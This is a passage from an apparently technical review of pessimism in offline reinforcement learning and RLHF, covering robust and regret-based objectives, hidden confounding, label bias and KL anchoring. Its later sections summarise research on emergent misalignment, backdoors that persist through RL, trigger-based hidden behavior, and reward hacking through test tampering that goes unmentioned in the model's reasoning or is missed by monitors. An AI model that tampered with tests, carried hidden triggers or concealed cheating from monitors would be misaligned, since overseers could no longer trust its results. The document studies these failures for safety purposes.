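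Sahu and Wells prove that the squared error in the learned parameters shrinks as $1/n$ for the Wasserstein and KL versions, under assumptions that include linear rewards and good coverage throughout the ball. They conclude that robustness doesn't slow statistical convergence. But the theorem measures the distance to the best *robust* policy, so it doesn't show how much average quality is lost by choosing that policy. It also doesn't show whether future users' preferences lie inside the ball.

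## When is pessimism too restrictive?

Every pessimistic method gives up some possible gains to avoid possible losses. This drawback is clearest when the data contain nothing about one of the options. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2026) studies a bandit with two arms and 100 pulls. The data contain only pulls of the first arm, which gives a reward of 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise.

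In an ensemble of reward models fitted to these records, predictions disagree roughly ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. If the agent subtracts a large enough multiple of this disagreement from the reward, it always pulls the first arm, even if the second arm would give a reward every time. It therefore never collects the evidence that would reduce the disagreement.

A *Bayesian* agent maximizes its average return over the plausible models instead of preparing for the worst one:

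$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[ J_M(\pi) \right].$$

Here $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the probability of model $M$ given the data. The policy can depend on everything that has happened since deployment, so it can test the second arm and then commit to the better one. Suppose the agent pulls the second arm ten times and keeps using it if at least six pulls give a reward. If the arm gives a reward 10% of the time, the test lowers the expected total from 50 points to about 46. If it gives a reward 90% of the time, the total rises to about 90. In Ni and colleagues' simulations, the Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the pessimist when the second arm was the worse one, and much better when the second arm was superior.

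### A Bayesian agent on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues' algorithm for larger problems, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment. It repeatedly picks one at random and uses it to simulate the policy from a recorded situation. Each simulation stops when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data. The policy has a memory, so it can adapt to whichever environment it is used in.

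Without a penalty, the main danger is overestimation, because each simulation ends with an estimate of all later rewards that may be far too high. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an estimate that is 100 points too high adds 95 points to the starting value if the simulation lasts 5 steps, but only 8 points if it lasts 256. NEUBAY therefore uses long simulations, often of several hundred steps. When a stricter limit on disagreement ended the simulations sooner, the average score on 12 datasets of simulated robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

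NEUBAY had the highest mean score on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of these gains were statistically significant. It trailed the best competitor on all four benchmark averages:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (object manipulation) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

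The last two rows include only competitors that also learn a model of the environment.

NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the quality and coverage of the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of poor behavior, 5 of 7 with mediocre behavior and moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 with mediocre behavior and narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues suspect that its models don't represent uncertainty well enough in the narrow datasets.

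Adding a penalty to NEUBAY had mixed effects. On D4RL locomotion, a light penalty left the average almost unchanged, and the heaviest lowered it to 57.4. But on one hopper dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, and the tasks that gained most needed different penalty weights. Ni and colleagues used true scores to choose two other settings for each dataset, as developers of competing methods commonly do, so the results don't show how to choose between the approaches from records alone.

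The benchmarks also only partly support the lesson of the bandit. A version of NEUBAY without memory, which can't learn from earlier events in an episode, scored 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and 66.8 on NeoRL, where it did slightly better than the full version. Memory was essential only in the mazes. Without it, the average score on the four maze tasks that NEUBAY could sometimes solve fell from 43.2 to 1.3.

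### When a test could be the last

Mistakes in the bandit do little harm, since a bad pull loses at most one point. Ni and colleagues recommend their method when the agent can adapt after deployment, and suggest restoring the penalties when safety is critical.

To see why, suppose there is a 60% chance that the second arm gives a reward 90% of the time, and a 40% chance that the first pull ends the game with nothing. An agent that never tries the second arm expects 50 points, and one that always uses it expects $0.6 \times 90 = 54$. The Bayesian agent therefore tries it and accepts a 40% chance of losing everything. That risk may be sensible in a game, but few people would accept it for a patient who could have had a treatment that works.

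The 60% is also hard to justify. Because nobody has tried the arm, the probability comes from the agent's prior beliefs, or from how a set of neural networks happens to extrapolate. At 50%, the expected score from trying the arm would be 45, and the agent wouldn't try it. A worst-case rule doesn't need this probability. Deferring to a mentor can also avoid the gamble, but only if the mentor knows something about the arm.

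### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

A less drastic change is to keep the worst case but measure it differently. Suppose a hospital's usual treatment saves 50% of patients. A new treatment saves 90% if one theory of the disease is right and 45% if another is:

| Treatment | Survival under theory 1 | Survival under theory 2 | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40 points |
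| New | 90% | 45% | 45% | 5 points |

The best worst-case value belongs to the usual treatment. But if theory 1 is right, choosing it costs 40 lives per 100 patients compared with the better option, whereas the new treatment never costs more than 5. A rule that minimizes worst-case regret picks the new treatment:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \left\{ \max_{\pi'} J_M(\pi') - J_M(\pi) \right\}.$$

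A missed gain adds as much regret as an equal loss. If the new treatment saved only 15% under theory 2, its worst regret would be 35 points and the rule would still choose it, although 35 more patients per 100 might die. A baseline guarantee with a small margin would rule out this choice.

Adding an option can also change the rule's choice, even if that option is not chosen. Suppose the table also included a third treatment that saves nobody under theory 1 and everyone under theory 2. The worst regrets would become 50 points for the usual treatment, 55 for the new one and 90 for the third, so the rule would switch back to the usual treatment.

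Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply worst-case regret to learned rewards. For each prompt, their ambiguity set contains every assignment of rewards whose total difference from the learned scores, added up over the responses, is at most $\delta$. Take two responses with learned scores of 1 and 0.5, and $\delta = 1$:

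| Policy | Probability of first response | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the scores | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best worst-case value | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Best worst-case regret | 75% | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Here, optimizing worst-case value splits the probability evenly between the responses despite their different scores, while optimizing worst-case regret still favors the response with the higher score. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned scores rank the responses correctly, the regret rule achieves at least as much true reward as the value rule, even when the scores themselves are wrong.

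If the ranking is wrong, the even split can do better than the regret rule. The set also allows true rewards of 0.5 and 1, in which case the even split earns 0.75 and the regret rule earns 0.625. A reward model that overrates bad responses makes this kind of mistake, so the theorem covers the easier case, where the ranking is right.

The practical version modifies GRPO by adding a bonus to responses that have high scores but low current probabilities, and it increases $\delta$ as the model moves away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues tested it on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, without a KL penalty. A separate gold reward model measured the improvement over the starting model:

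| Method | Highest gold reward during training |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value (standard robust optimization) | 0.79 |

Optimizing this version of worst-case value was therefore worse than using the learned reward without any protection. The evidence for optimizing regret instead is weaker. A simpler regret method, with a bonus for only one response in each group, reached 1.17, below both PPO and GRPO. The researchers also used the gold model to set the initial $\delta$, tune the method and find each peak. A developer who has only the learned reward can't do any of this, and the gold model may itself be wrong about what people want.

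### Worst cases that cannot occur together

Some pessimistic methods minimize each option's reward separately, which can produce an impossible combination of rewards. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies how to pick a correct answer from several generated by a reference model. Each answer is either right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0). The pessimistic method gives each answer the lowest reward that fits the training data and the assumption that at least one candidate is right.

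In one example, every prompt has two possible answers, X and Y. X is right for every prompt except possibly one unknown prompt, where Y is right. For a prompt outside the training data, X might be wrong because the prompt could be the exception, and Y might be wrong because the prompt could be an ordinary one. Both answers have a worst-case score of zero, so the pessimist has no basis for choosing between them.

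Yet always answering X is wrong on at most one prompt. With 1,000 equally common prompts, it is right at least 99.9% of the time, whichever reward function is true. No single reward function makes both answers wrong, so the two zeros come from different functions. The failure therefore comes from taking the minimum separately for each answer. An adversary that had to choose one reward function for all prompts could lower the accuracy of always answering X by at most 0.1 percentage points.

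Separate minima succeed in another of the paper's examples, where the answers have a known order and all answers up to an unknown cutoff are right. If the candidates include two different answers, only the earliest is certain to be right, and the pessimist picks it. A method that learns which answers are right before looking at the candidates can fail because the cutoff for a new prompt is unpredictable.

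Hanneke and colleagues propose a tournament that works in both cases:

1. From the training data, take pairs of answers to the same prompt and learn to predict which one is right when exactly one of them is.
2. For a new prompt, sample $k$ answers from the reference model.
3. Compare every pair and give the predicted winner a point.
4. Return an answer with the most points.

Suppose two of five candidate answers are right and the predictor never errs on a pair with one right and one wrong answer. Each right answer then beats all three wrong ones and has at least three points. A wrong answer can beat only the other two wrong ones, so it has at most two. A right answer therefore gets the top score, however the predictor compares two right answers or two wrong ones.

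If the reference model is right with probability at least $\gamma$ on every prompt, $k \ge \ln(2/\varepsilon)/\gamma$ candidates suffice for an error rate of $\varepsilon$, given enough training data. For $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 19 candidates. The number of training prompts needed grows roughly as $d k^2/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the largest number of answer pairs for which the possible reward functions allow every combination of winners. $d$ is 1 in the example with one exception. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a set of reward functions is learnable in this sense exactly when $d$ is finite.

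The theorem requires that the true reward function is in the set and takes only two values, and that new prompts and candidates come from the same distributions as the training data. It would not apply to a policy that moves far from the reference model.

### The shape of the penalty

In *Generalization in offline RL* (2026), Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer argue that how a penalty varies between situations can matter more than its size, so reducing the penalty, which developers often do in response to excessive caution, can be the wrong adjustment.

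They use a simulated robot arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle, while its hand has to reach the center. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements are best. The training positions are 90 degrees apart, and the test uses other positions. In the first experiment, a neural network learned values that the researchers had deliberately lowered, either equally in all four rotated versions of a situation or unequally. The best possible return is about 1:

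| Largest reduction in value | Test return, equal reductions | Test return, unequal reductions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Even extreme pessimism did no harm when the reductions were equal. When they were unequal, the network learned false differences between positions and applied them to positions it had never seen. This explains only part of the last drop, because the network also did badly on the training positions, with a return of 0.51.

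Weltevrede and colleagues prove matching results for infinitely wide networks. Equal reductions of any size can allow optimal performance in new situations if the best action keeps a large enough lead. In some problems, a much smaller but unequal reduction guarantees failure.

Real records often produce unequal penalties. Suppose a new treatment cures 80% of patients in each of two groups, and the usual treatment, which has thousands of records, cures 70% in each. If 400 patients in the first group and 25 in the second have received the new treatment, subtracting a margin of $1/\sqrt{n}$ gives lower bounds of 0.75 and 0.60 on its cure rate. A pessimistic algorithm then gives the new treatment only to the first group, although it works equally well in both.

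One remedy is to train the policy to choose the same action in situations that should be equivalent. In the robot task, with mixed-quality data from a single shoulder position, an ordinary offline algorithm had a test return of 0.34. Adding rotated copies to the training data raised the return to 0.68. The return rose to 0.96 when the algorithm trained on the original data alone, with a penalty for differences between the policy's outputs in the original and rotated situations. This remedy requires knowing which situations are equivalent. If the two groups of patients respond differently, a policy trained to treat them alike could harm one group. The evidence also comes from only one simulated environment.

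### Information that a cautious policy never collects

In the earlier clinic example, a pessimist gives everyone treatment A, so after another 100,000 patients there are still only four records of treatment B. If 40 more patients had received B at the start and recovered at the same 75% rate, the pessimist would have chosen B.

The clinic could relax its caution in stages. Suppose A cures 60% and the clinic gives B to a random 2% of its next 2,000 patients. Even if B cured nobody, the overall recovery rate would fall only to 58.8%, so the trial satisfies a guarantee that recovery will fall no more than two points below the baseline. If the 40 results are good, B's lower bound rises and the clinic can give it to more patients. A margin based on the number of records shrinks automatically as records accumulate, but someone has to decide to reduce a fixed penalty.

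*Offline-to-online learning* similarly trains a policy on old records, then improves it through a limited amount of real interaction. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when the real task matched the records, the best starting point was a policy trained to avoid uncertainty. After changes to the simulated robot's gravity, friction and rewards, a policy trained only for high predicted reward did best.

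HiP3 keeps a pool of policies with different degrees of caution and chooses among them at each step based on the current state and the rewards so far, instead of reducing a penalty on a schedule. On 12 changed tasks, it averaged 77.3. MBPO, which learned from scratch without old records, averaged 59.4, and three methods that started from offline training averaged between 40 and 45. This suggests that offline training can leave a policy poorly prepared for change, but the methods differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to pessimism alone.

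HiP3's performance still drops at the start of online training, and it first ranks its policies by trying them on the new task. A variant that ranks them from old records avoids these trials and scored only slightly lower on four tasks (78.4 compared with 82.1). A hospital would also need a limit on the initial drop, which HiP3 doesn't provide.

### Doing better than people

Anchoring a policy to human behavior limits how far it can outperform people, because the limits on rare harms apply equally to rare successes. If people find the solution to a problem once in a million attempts, a policy that can make any outcome at most ten times as likely will find it at most once in 100,000 attempts. A KL limit loose enough to let the policy find the solution every time (13.8 nats) would also let it cause a one-in-a-million disaster every time, so no setting of the limit allows the solution but rules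 out an equally rare disaster.

A policy can still do much better than the average person by combining familiar actions. Suppose a treatment involves ten decisions, doctors make the best choice at each one half of the time, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. Only one treatment in 1,024 gets all ten right. But the records contain many examples of each correct choice, so an offline algorithm can learn to make all of them, though it can't discover a drug that no doctor has tried. The resulting policy is only 6.9 nats from the doctors' over the whole treatment.

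### When the cost is worth paying

Whether to leave the data depends on how much a trial could teach and how much it could destroy. A rough test is to go ahead if

$$N v > n c + h L.$$

Here $N$ is the number of later decisions that could use the result, and $v$ is the average gain per decision from having it. The trial has $n$ cases, each with an ordinary loss of at most $c$. $L$ is the worst irreversible harm, and $h$ is the highest probability of that harm consistent with the evidence. The test is therefore pessimistic about both kinds of loss but uses an average for the gains.

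Suppose every recovery rate for treatment B seemed equally likely before its first four patients. A trial on 40 more would then add about 0.11 expected recoveries per later patient, compared with using A forever. With 10,000 later patients, that is nearly 1,100 recoveries, while the trial can lose at most $40 \times 0.6 = 24$ recoveries. If nothing worse could happen, refusing to try B would be too cautious. With fewer than about 220 later patients, however, the possible loss would exceed the expected gain.

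Now suppose the trial might start an outbreak of a resistant infection that kills 100,000 people. If each death counts as one lost recovery, the trial passes only if the probability of an outbreak is below about 1%, and four treatments without an outbreak can't show that the risk is that low. Here the clinic should stay pessimistic and give up the trial's possible benefits, unless it can reduce the harm. If isolating the patients limited the deaths from an outbreak to 100, the trial would pass this test even if an outbreak were certain, although the clinic might still refuse on ethical grounds.

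## Which failures does pessimism miss?

Pessimism gives up some gains but doesn't reliably prevent losses. Every lower bound depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and when one of them is false, the bound can be higher than the true value. This can happen when reward errors are heavy-tailed, when all the models in an ensemble make the same mistake, or when a situation is unlike any in the data. It can also happen in familiar situations with plenty of data.

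### When more data makes the bound worse

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild form of a disease and half have a severe form, and the records don't say which. A drug lowers everyone's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, from 90% to 80% in mild cases and from 50% to 40% in severe ones. Doctors can recognize severe cases and worry about side effects, so they give the drug to 80% of mild patients but only 20% of severe ones. Of the patients who receive the drug, 72% recover ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4$). Of the others, 58% recover ($0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5$). The drug looks 14 points better than no drug, although it is 10 points worse.

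This is *hidden confounding*: a factor missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. A margin for error doesn't help, because both options have many records. If the hospital gave everyone the drug, 60% would recover, but Hoeffding's inequality gives these 95% lower bounds when 72% of treated patients recover:

| Treated patients in the records | Lower bound | True recovery rate if everyone is treated |
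|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.8% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 68.1% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 71.6% | 60% |

With more data, the bound converges to the wrong value. A hospital that relies on the bound and treats everyone lowers the recovery rate from 65% under the doctors' own choices to 60%. The baseline guarantee therefore fails for any margin below five percentage points. The comparator guarantee also fails, because the policy of never using the drug is well covered by the data and would give a 70% recovery rate. The worst-case guarantee fails because the true recovery rate is below the certified one.

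*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes an observational study that found 40–50% less coronary heart disease among women who took hormone replacement therapy. In the parallel randomized trial, researchers stopped the treatment early because heart disease had become dangerously more common. The results probably differed partly because women who chose the therapy tended to have healthier habits.

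### Bounds that allow for hidden factors

Kallus and Zhou's remedy is an ambiguity set for the doctors' choices. Let $\tilde e(x)$ be the recorded share of patients with features $x$ who received a treatment, and let $e(x,y)$ be the true share among those who would have outcome $y$ under it. The designer chooses a number $\Gamma \ge 1$ and assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{e(x,y)\,/\,(1-e(x,y))}{\tilde e(x)\,/\,(1-\tilde e(x))} \;\le\; \Gamma .$$

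At $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding. In the hospital example, half of all patients receive the drug, and the worst case then simply divides or multiplies the recorded odds of recovery by $\Gamma$:

| $\Gamma$ | Lowest rate with drug | Lowest rate without drug | Highest rate without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 58% | 58% |
| 1.2 | 68% | 54% | 62% |
| 2.33 | 52% | 37% | 76% |

The example requires a $\Gamma$ of at least 2.33. Of the patients who would not recover without the drug, 70% did not receive it, so their odds of going untreated were 7 to 3, whereas the odds estimated from the records are even.

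Kallus and Zhou choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline. If the baseline is never to use the drug, switching to it could lower the rate by 24 points at $\Gamma = 2.33$, so the hospital doesn't switch. At $\Gamma = 1.2$, the method wrongly guarantees a gain of about six points. Maximizing worst-case value would wrongly favor the drug even with the right $\Gamma$, because the lowest possible rate is 52% with the drug and 37% without it. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which extends the improvement rule to any given baseline policy, notes that the two rules agree when there is no hidden confounding.

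Kallus and Zhou prove that their policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof requires a large enough $\Gamma$ and some minimum chance of each treatment for every patient. One can't determine the right $\Gamma$ from the data. As a guide, one can leave out a recorded factor such as age and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change, but this assumes that the unrecorded factors matter no more than age does.

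They tested the method on the hormone data, learning policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluating them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, minus an artificial bonus for treated women to represent the relief of menopausal symptoms. With a moderate bonus, policies that ignored hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policies did better for some values of $\Gamma$. With a large bonus, the robust method treated too few women and did worse than an ordinary method.

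Another remedy is to find recorded *proxies* for the hidden factor. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (Lu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses past and current observations as proxies. In the hospital, these might be two blood tests that each partly reflect severity. The algorithm uses the proxies to correct its value estimates, then chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic value. Its loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records, if the data cover the best policy. For linear models with $d$ features and $H$ steps, the bound scales as $\sqrt{H^3 d / n}$, so a task ten times as long can require 1,000 times as many records. The correction fails if the proxies carry too little information about the hidden factor, for example when doctors judge severity by how a patient looks and the blood tests don't reflect it.

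### Labels that are all wrong in the same way

Labeling errors can mislead a pessimist in much the same way. Random errors do limited damage. If people prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time and 10% of the labels are flipped by accident, the recorded preference falls to 82%, which still favors the better answer. But a bias that all raters share can reverse the ranking without creating any disagreement that would increase the margin for error.

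Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe such biases in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. For example, raters may reward an authoritative tone or certain formatting. Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem, because the reward then has the judge's blind spots.

Developers can audit the labels. Suppose raters marked 90% of a policy's answers correct, and experts recheck 100 of the labels at random and find five errors. At 95% confidence, the labels' true error rate could be as high as about 10%, so the developers can be confident only that at least about 80% of the answers are correct. Collecting more unaudited labels won't raise that figure. The audit also assumes that the experts don't share the raters' bias. Without an audit, the baseline and comparator guarantees apply to the raters' approval, which may differ from quality.

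### When the fallback is unsafe

Many pessimistic methods return to familiar behavior when evidence is scarce, which helps only if that behavior is acceptable. Suppose clinicians give 2% of patients a treatment that kills half of those who receive it, and the algorithm has too few records to judge it. SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities for actions with few records, so it will keep using the treatment, and one patient in 100 will keep dying from it. The baseline guarantee still holds. The precedent guarantee doesn't help, because patients have died this way before. The hospital needs an absolute limit on deaths, which a worst-case guarantee can provide if the ambiguity set contains the true death rate.

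Pessimism can also miss changes that occurred after the hospital collected its data. Suppose antibiotic A cured 70% of 1,000 patients and B cured 60% of another 1,000, and doctors give each to half of their patients. A pessimistic policy gives everyone A. If the bacteria have since become resistant to A, so that it cures only 30% while B still cures 60%, the doctors' mixture would cure 45%. The new policy would be 15 points worse than this baseline, so the baseline guarantee fails. Monitoring can catch such a large change quickly. If only six of the next 20 patients on A recover, the 95% upper bound on its cure rate is 57%, well below the old 70%. This works only if results arrive soon and the hospital can tolerate the treatment failures needed to detect the change.

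### Anchoring to a clean reference model

For language models, the fallback is the reference model. Several studies have tested KL penalties against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples causes a model to misbehave on unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers from four fields. The table shows how often it then gave misaligned answers to general questions:

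| Training data | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% |

The penalty worked well here, but it measured distance from the original model, which the researchers assumed was aligned. The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. On algebra problems with redefined symbols, ordinary training reached 30–38% accuracy, compared with at most 1% under the penalty. On questions in Faroese, which the model also had to learn, the penalty did no harm.

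The figures warrant caution because each comes from a single run, and because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment and its apparent reversal depend on minor properties of the training data, such as response length.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested a KL penalty against a subtler problem. A model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when these seem unrelated to the trait. For example, a student model may adopt its teacher's favorite animal after training on lists of numbers that the teacher wrote. Ordinary training on these lists raised the probability of naming that animal by 3.0 percentage points on average. A penalty that was strong early in training and then faded reduced the rise to 0.2 points. When the students learned from worked mathematics solutions instead, they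 kept most of their gain in accuracy under the penalty (22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without it).

### Anchoring to a compromised one

The same penalty can preserve harm if the reference policy already gives harmful responses. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) also shows that the penalty leaves the relative odds of equally rewarded responses unchanged. If the reference gives a harmful response 5% of the time, and the reward model scores it the same as every other response, the best policy also gives it 5% of the time, whatever the strength of the penalty. Removing the response would increase the divergence from the reference by only 0.05 nats, but the training objective doesn't favor removing it unless its reward is lower.

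*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that researchers have overlooked the choice of reference model. Developers almost always use the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning, and may have built it from someone else's model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that hidden behavior inherited from a supplied model can survive ordinary reinforcement learning with a light KL penalty. In one model, the behavior occurred in 20% of test cases both before and after reinforcement learning.

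Checking the training data may not reveal such behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy instructed to answer in German. Every prompt contained the name Michael, and no list contained a German word. After this training, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists whose prompts contained other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

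Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the first dataset, so training links the German trait mainly to the task. The ordinary lists show that the task without the name does not go with German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The same thing happened with examples of cheating on tasks. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the special prompt used with the cheating examples, but didn't change under a normal prompt.

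An audit of the suspect examples alone could therefore find them harmless. Tests of the finished model can also miss the behavior if the trigger is rare. Anchoring to an older model avoids problems introduced since then, but not problems the older model already had. The baseline and comparator guarantees can still hold in these cases, because they are only relative to a reference that was never safe.

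### When people respond to the policy

People may change their behavior once they know how a policy works. Suppose a college finds that 80% of 1,000 past students with high test scores graduated. The 95% lower bound is 76%, so the college announces that it will admit everyone with a high score. Another 500 applicants, who each have a 50% chance of graduating, retake the test until they qualify. The graduation rate falls to 70%, below the certified 76%. A worst-case guarantee holds only if its ambiguity set includes the ways applicants might respond to each policy.

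Yu and colleagues study this kind of problem in their work on information asymmetry, which combines pessimism with a correction for unrecorded factors. In their model, a decision-maker acts first, and each person then does whatever brings the largest immediate benefit. That person's choice depends on private characteristics that also affect the outcome, so the records are confounded.

The correction uses the decision-maker's past actions as an *instrument*. An instrument changes people's behavior but is unrelated to their private characteristics, and it affects the outcome only through recorded variables. Suppose the college emphasized test scores in some randomly chosen years. If average scores rose by 50 points in those years but graduation rates did not change, then raising a score by retaking the test doesn't help anyone graduate, even though students with higher scores usually graduate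 more often. The algorithm finds all models that fit such evidence and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. Its loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ recorded episodes if the data cover the best policy.

The theory assumes that people consider only their immediate reward, so it would not apply to students who spend years preparing for an admissions rule. In language-model training, the evaluator can also change along with the policy. Wang and colleagues warn that the two may adapt to each other in ways that make a shared blind spot permanent.

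### Harms that the reward leaves out

A reward can be accurate about what it measures and still omit a harm. Suppose a programming agent earns 1 if its code passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. The reference model tampers with the tests in 1% of attempts, and these attempts always pass. At $\beta = 0.2$, the best KL-penalized policy tampers more often on harder tasks:

| Share of honest attempts that pass | Share of tampering after training |
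|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 38% |

More data would not help, because the reward is already correct about whether the tests passed. The baseline, comparator and worst-case guarantees can all hold for the pass rate while tampering becomes common. The precedent guarantee doesn't depend on a reward, but it still allows tampering because the reference policy already tampers.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming tasks with three deliberate loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. All the models learned to exploit the loopholes at most of the penalty strengths tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02). One model's average rate of misaligned behavior in other tests was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with the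 strongest. In a few comparisons, models trained with the strongest penalty were also more likely to use a loophole without mentioning it in their written reasoning. That would make cheating harder to monitor, but the study had too few runs to establish that the penalty was the cause.

The obvious fix is to account for the harm in the reward, which requires someone to identify the harm and detect it. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of tampering and gives those attempts a reward of 0. In the hardest case above, tampering falls from 38% to about 6% of attempts, but the monitor misses almost all of the tampering that remains. A developer who measures success by how often the monitor raises an alarm would think the problem was nearly solved.

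### Small departures in a long task

Suppose an agent's task takes 10,000 steps, and at each step the reference model has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting an important file. Over the whole task, the risk is about 1%. A developer limits the KL divergence to 0.0001 nats per step. *Pinsker's inequality* says that the probability of any event can then change by at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2} = \sqrt{0.00005} \approx 0.007$$

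at each step, or 0.7 percentage points. This sounds reassuring, but within the limit the agent can make a deletion about 38 times as likely at every step. The risk over the whole task then rises to 31%.

*Patcher* (2026) proposes a way to repair compromised language models. It uses Pinsker's inequality to bound how much a repair changes the model's next-token probabilities on a set of anchoring texts. This bound doesn't cover new texts the model may reach after several small departures.

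The developer could instead limit the divergence over the whole task. To keep the risk of a deletion below 2%, the total limit would need to be about 0.004 nats, which is 250 times less per step than before. This assumes the developer knows how long the task will be and that the reference's own risk is acceptable.

The baseline guarantee can also weaken through repeated updates. Suppose a hospital updates its policy ten times, each time with a 95% guarantee that the new version is at most one percentage point worse than the last. Even if every guarantee holds, the final policy may be ten points worse than the original, and the chance that at least one guarantee fails could be as high as 50%. The hospital can avoid this by comparing every version with the original policy and allowing each comparison only a 0.5% chance of failure. But because it no longer uses the original policy, it must assume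 that the old records still show how well that policy would work today. The precedent guarantee doesn't weaken this way, because its limit on risk covers the agent's whole lifetime.
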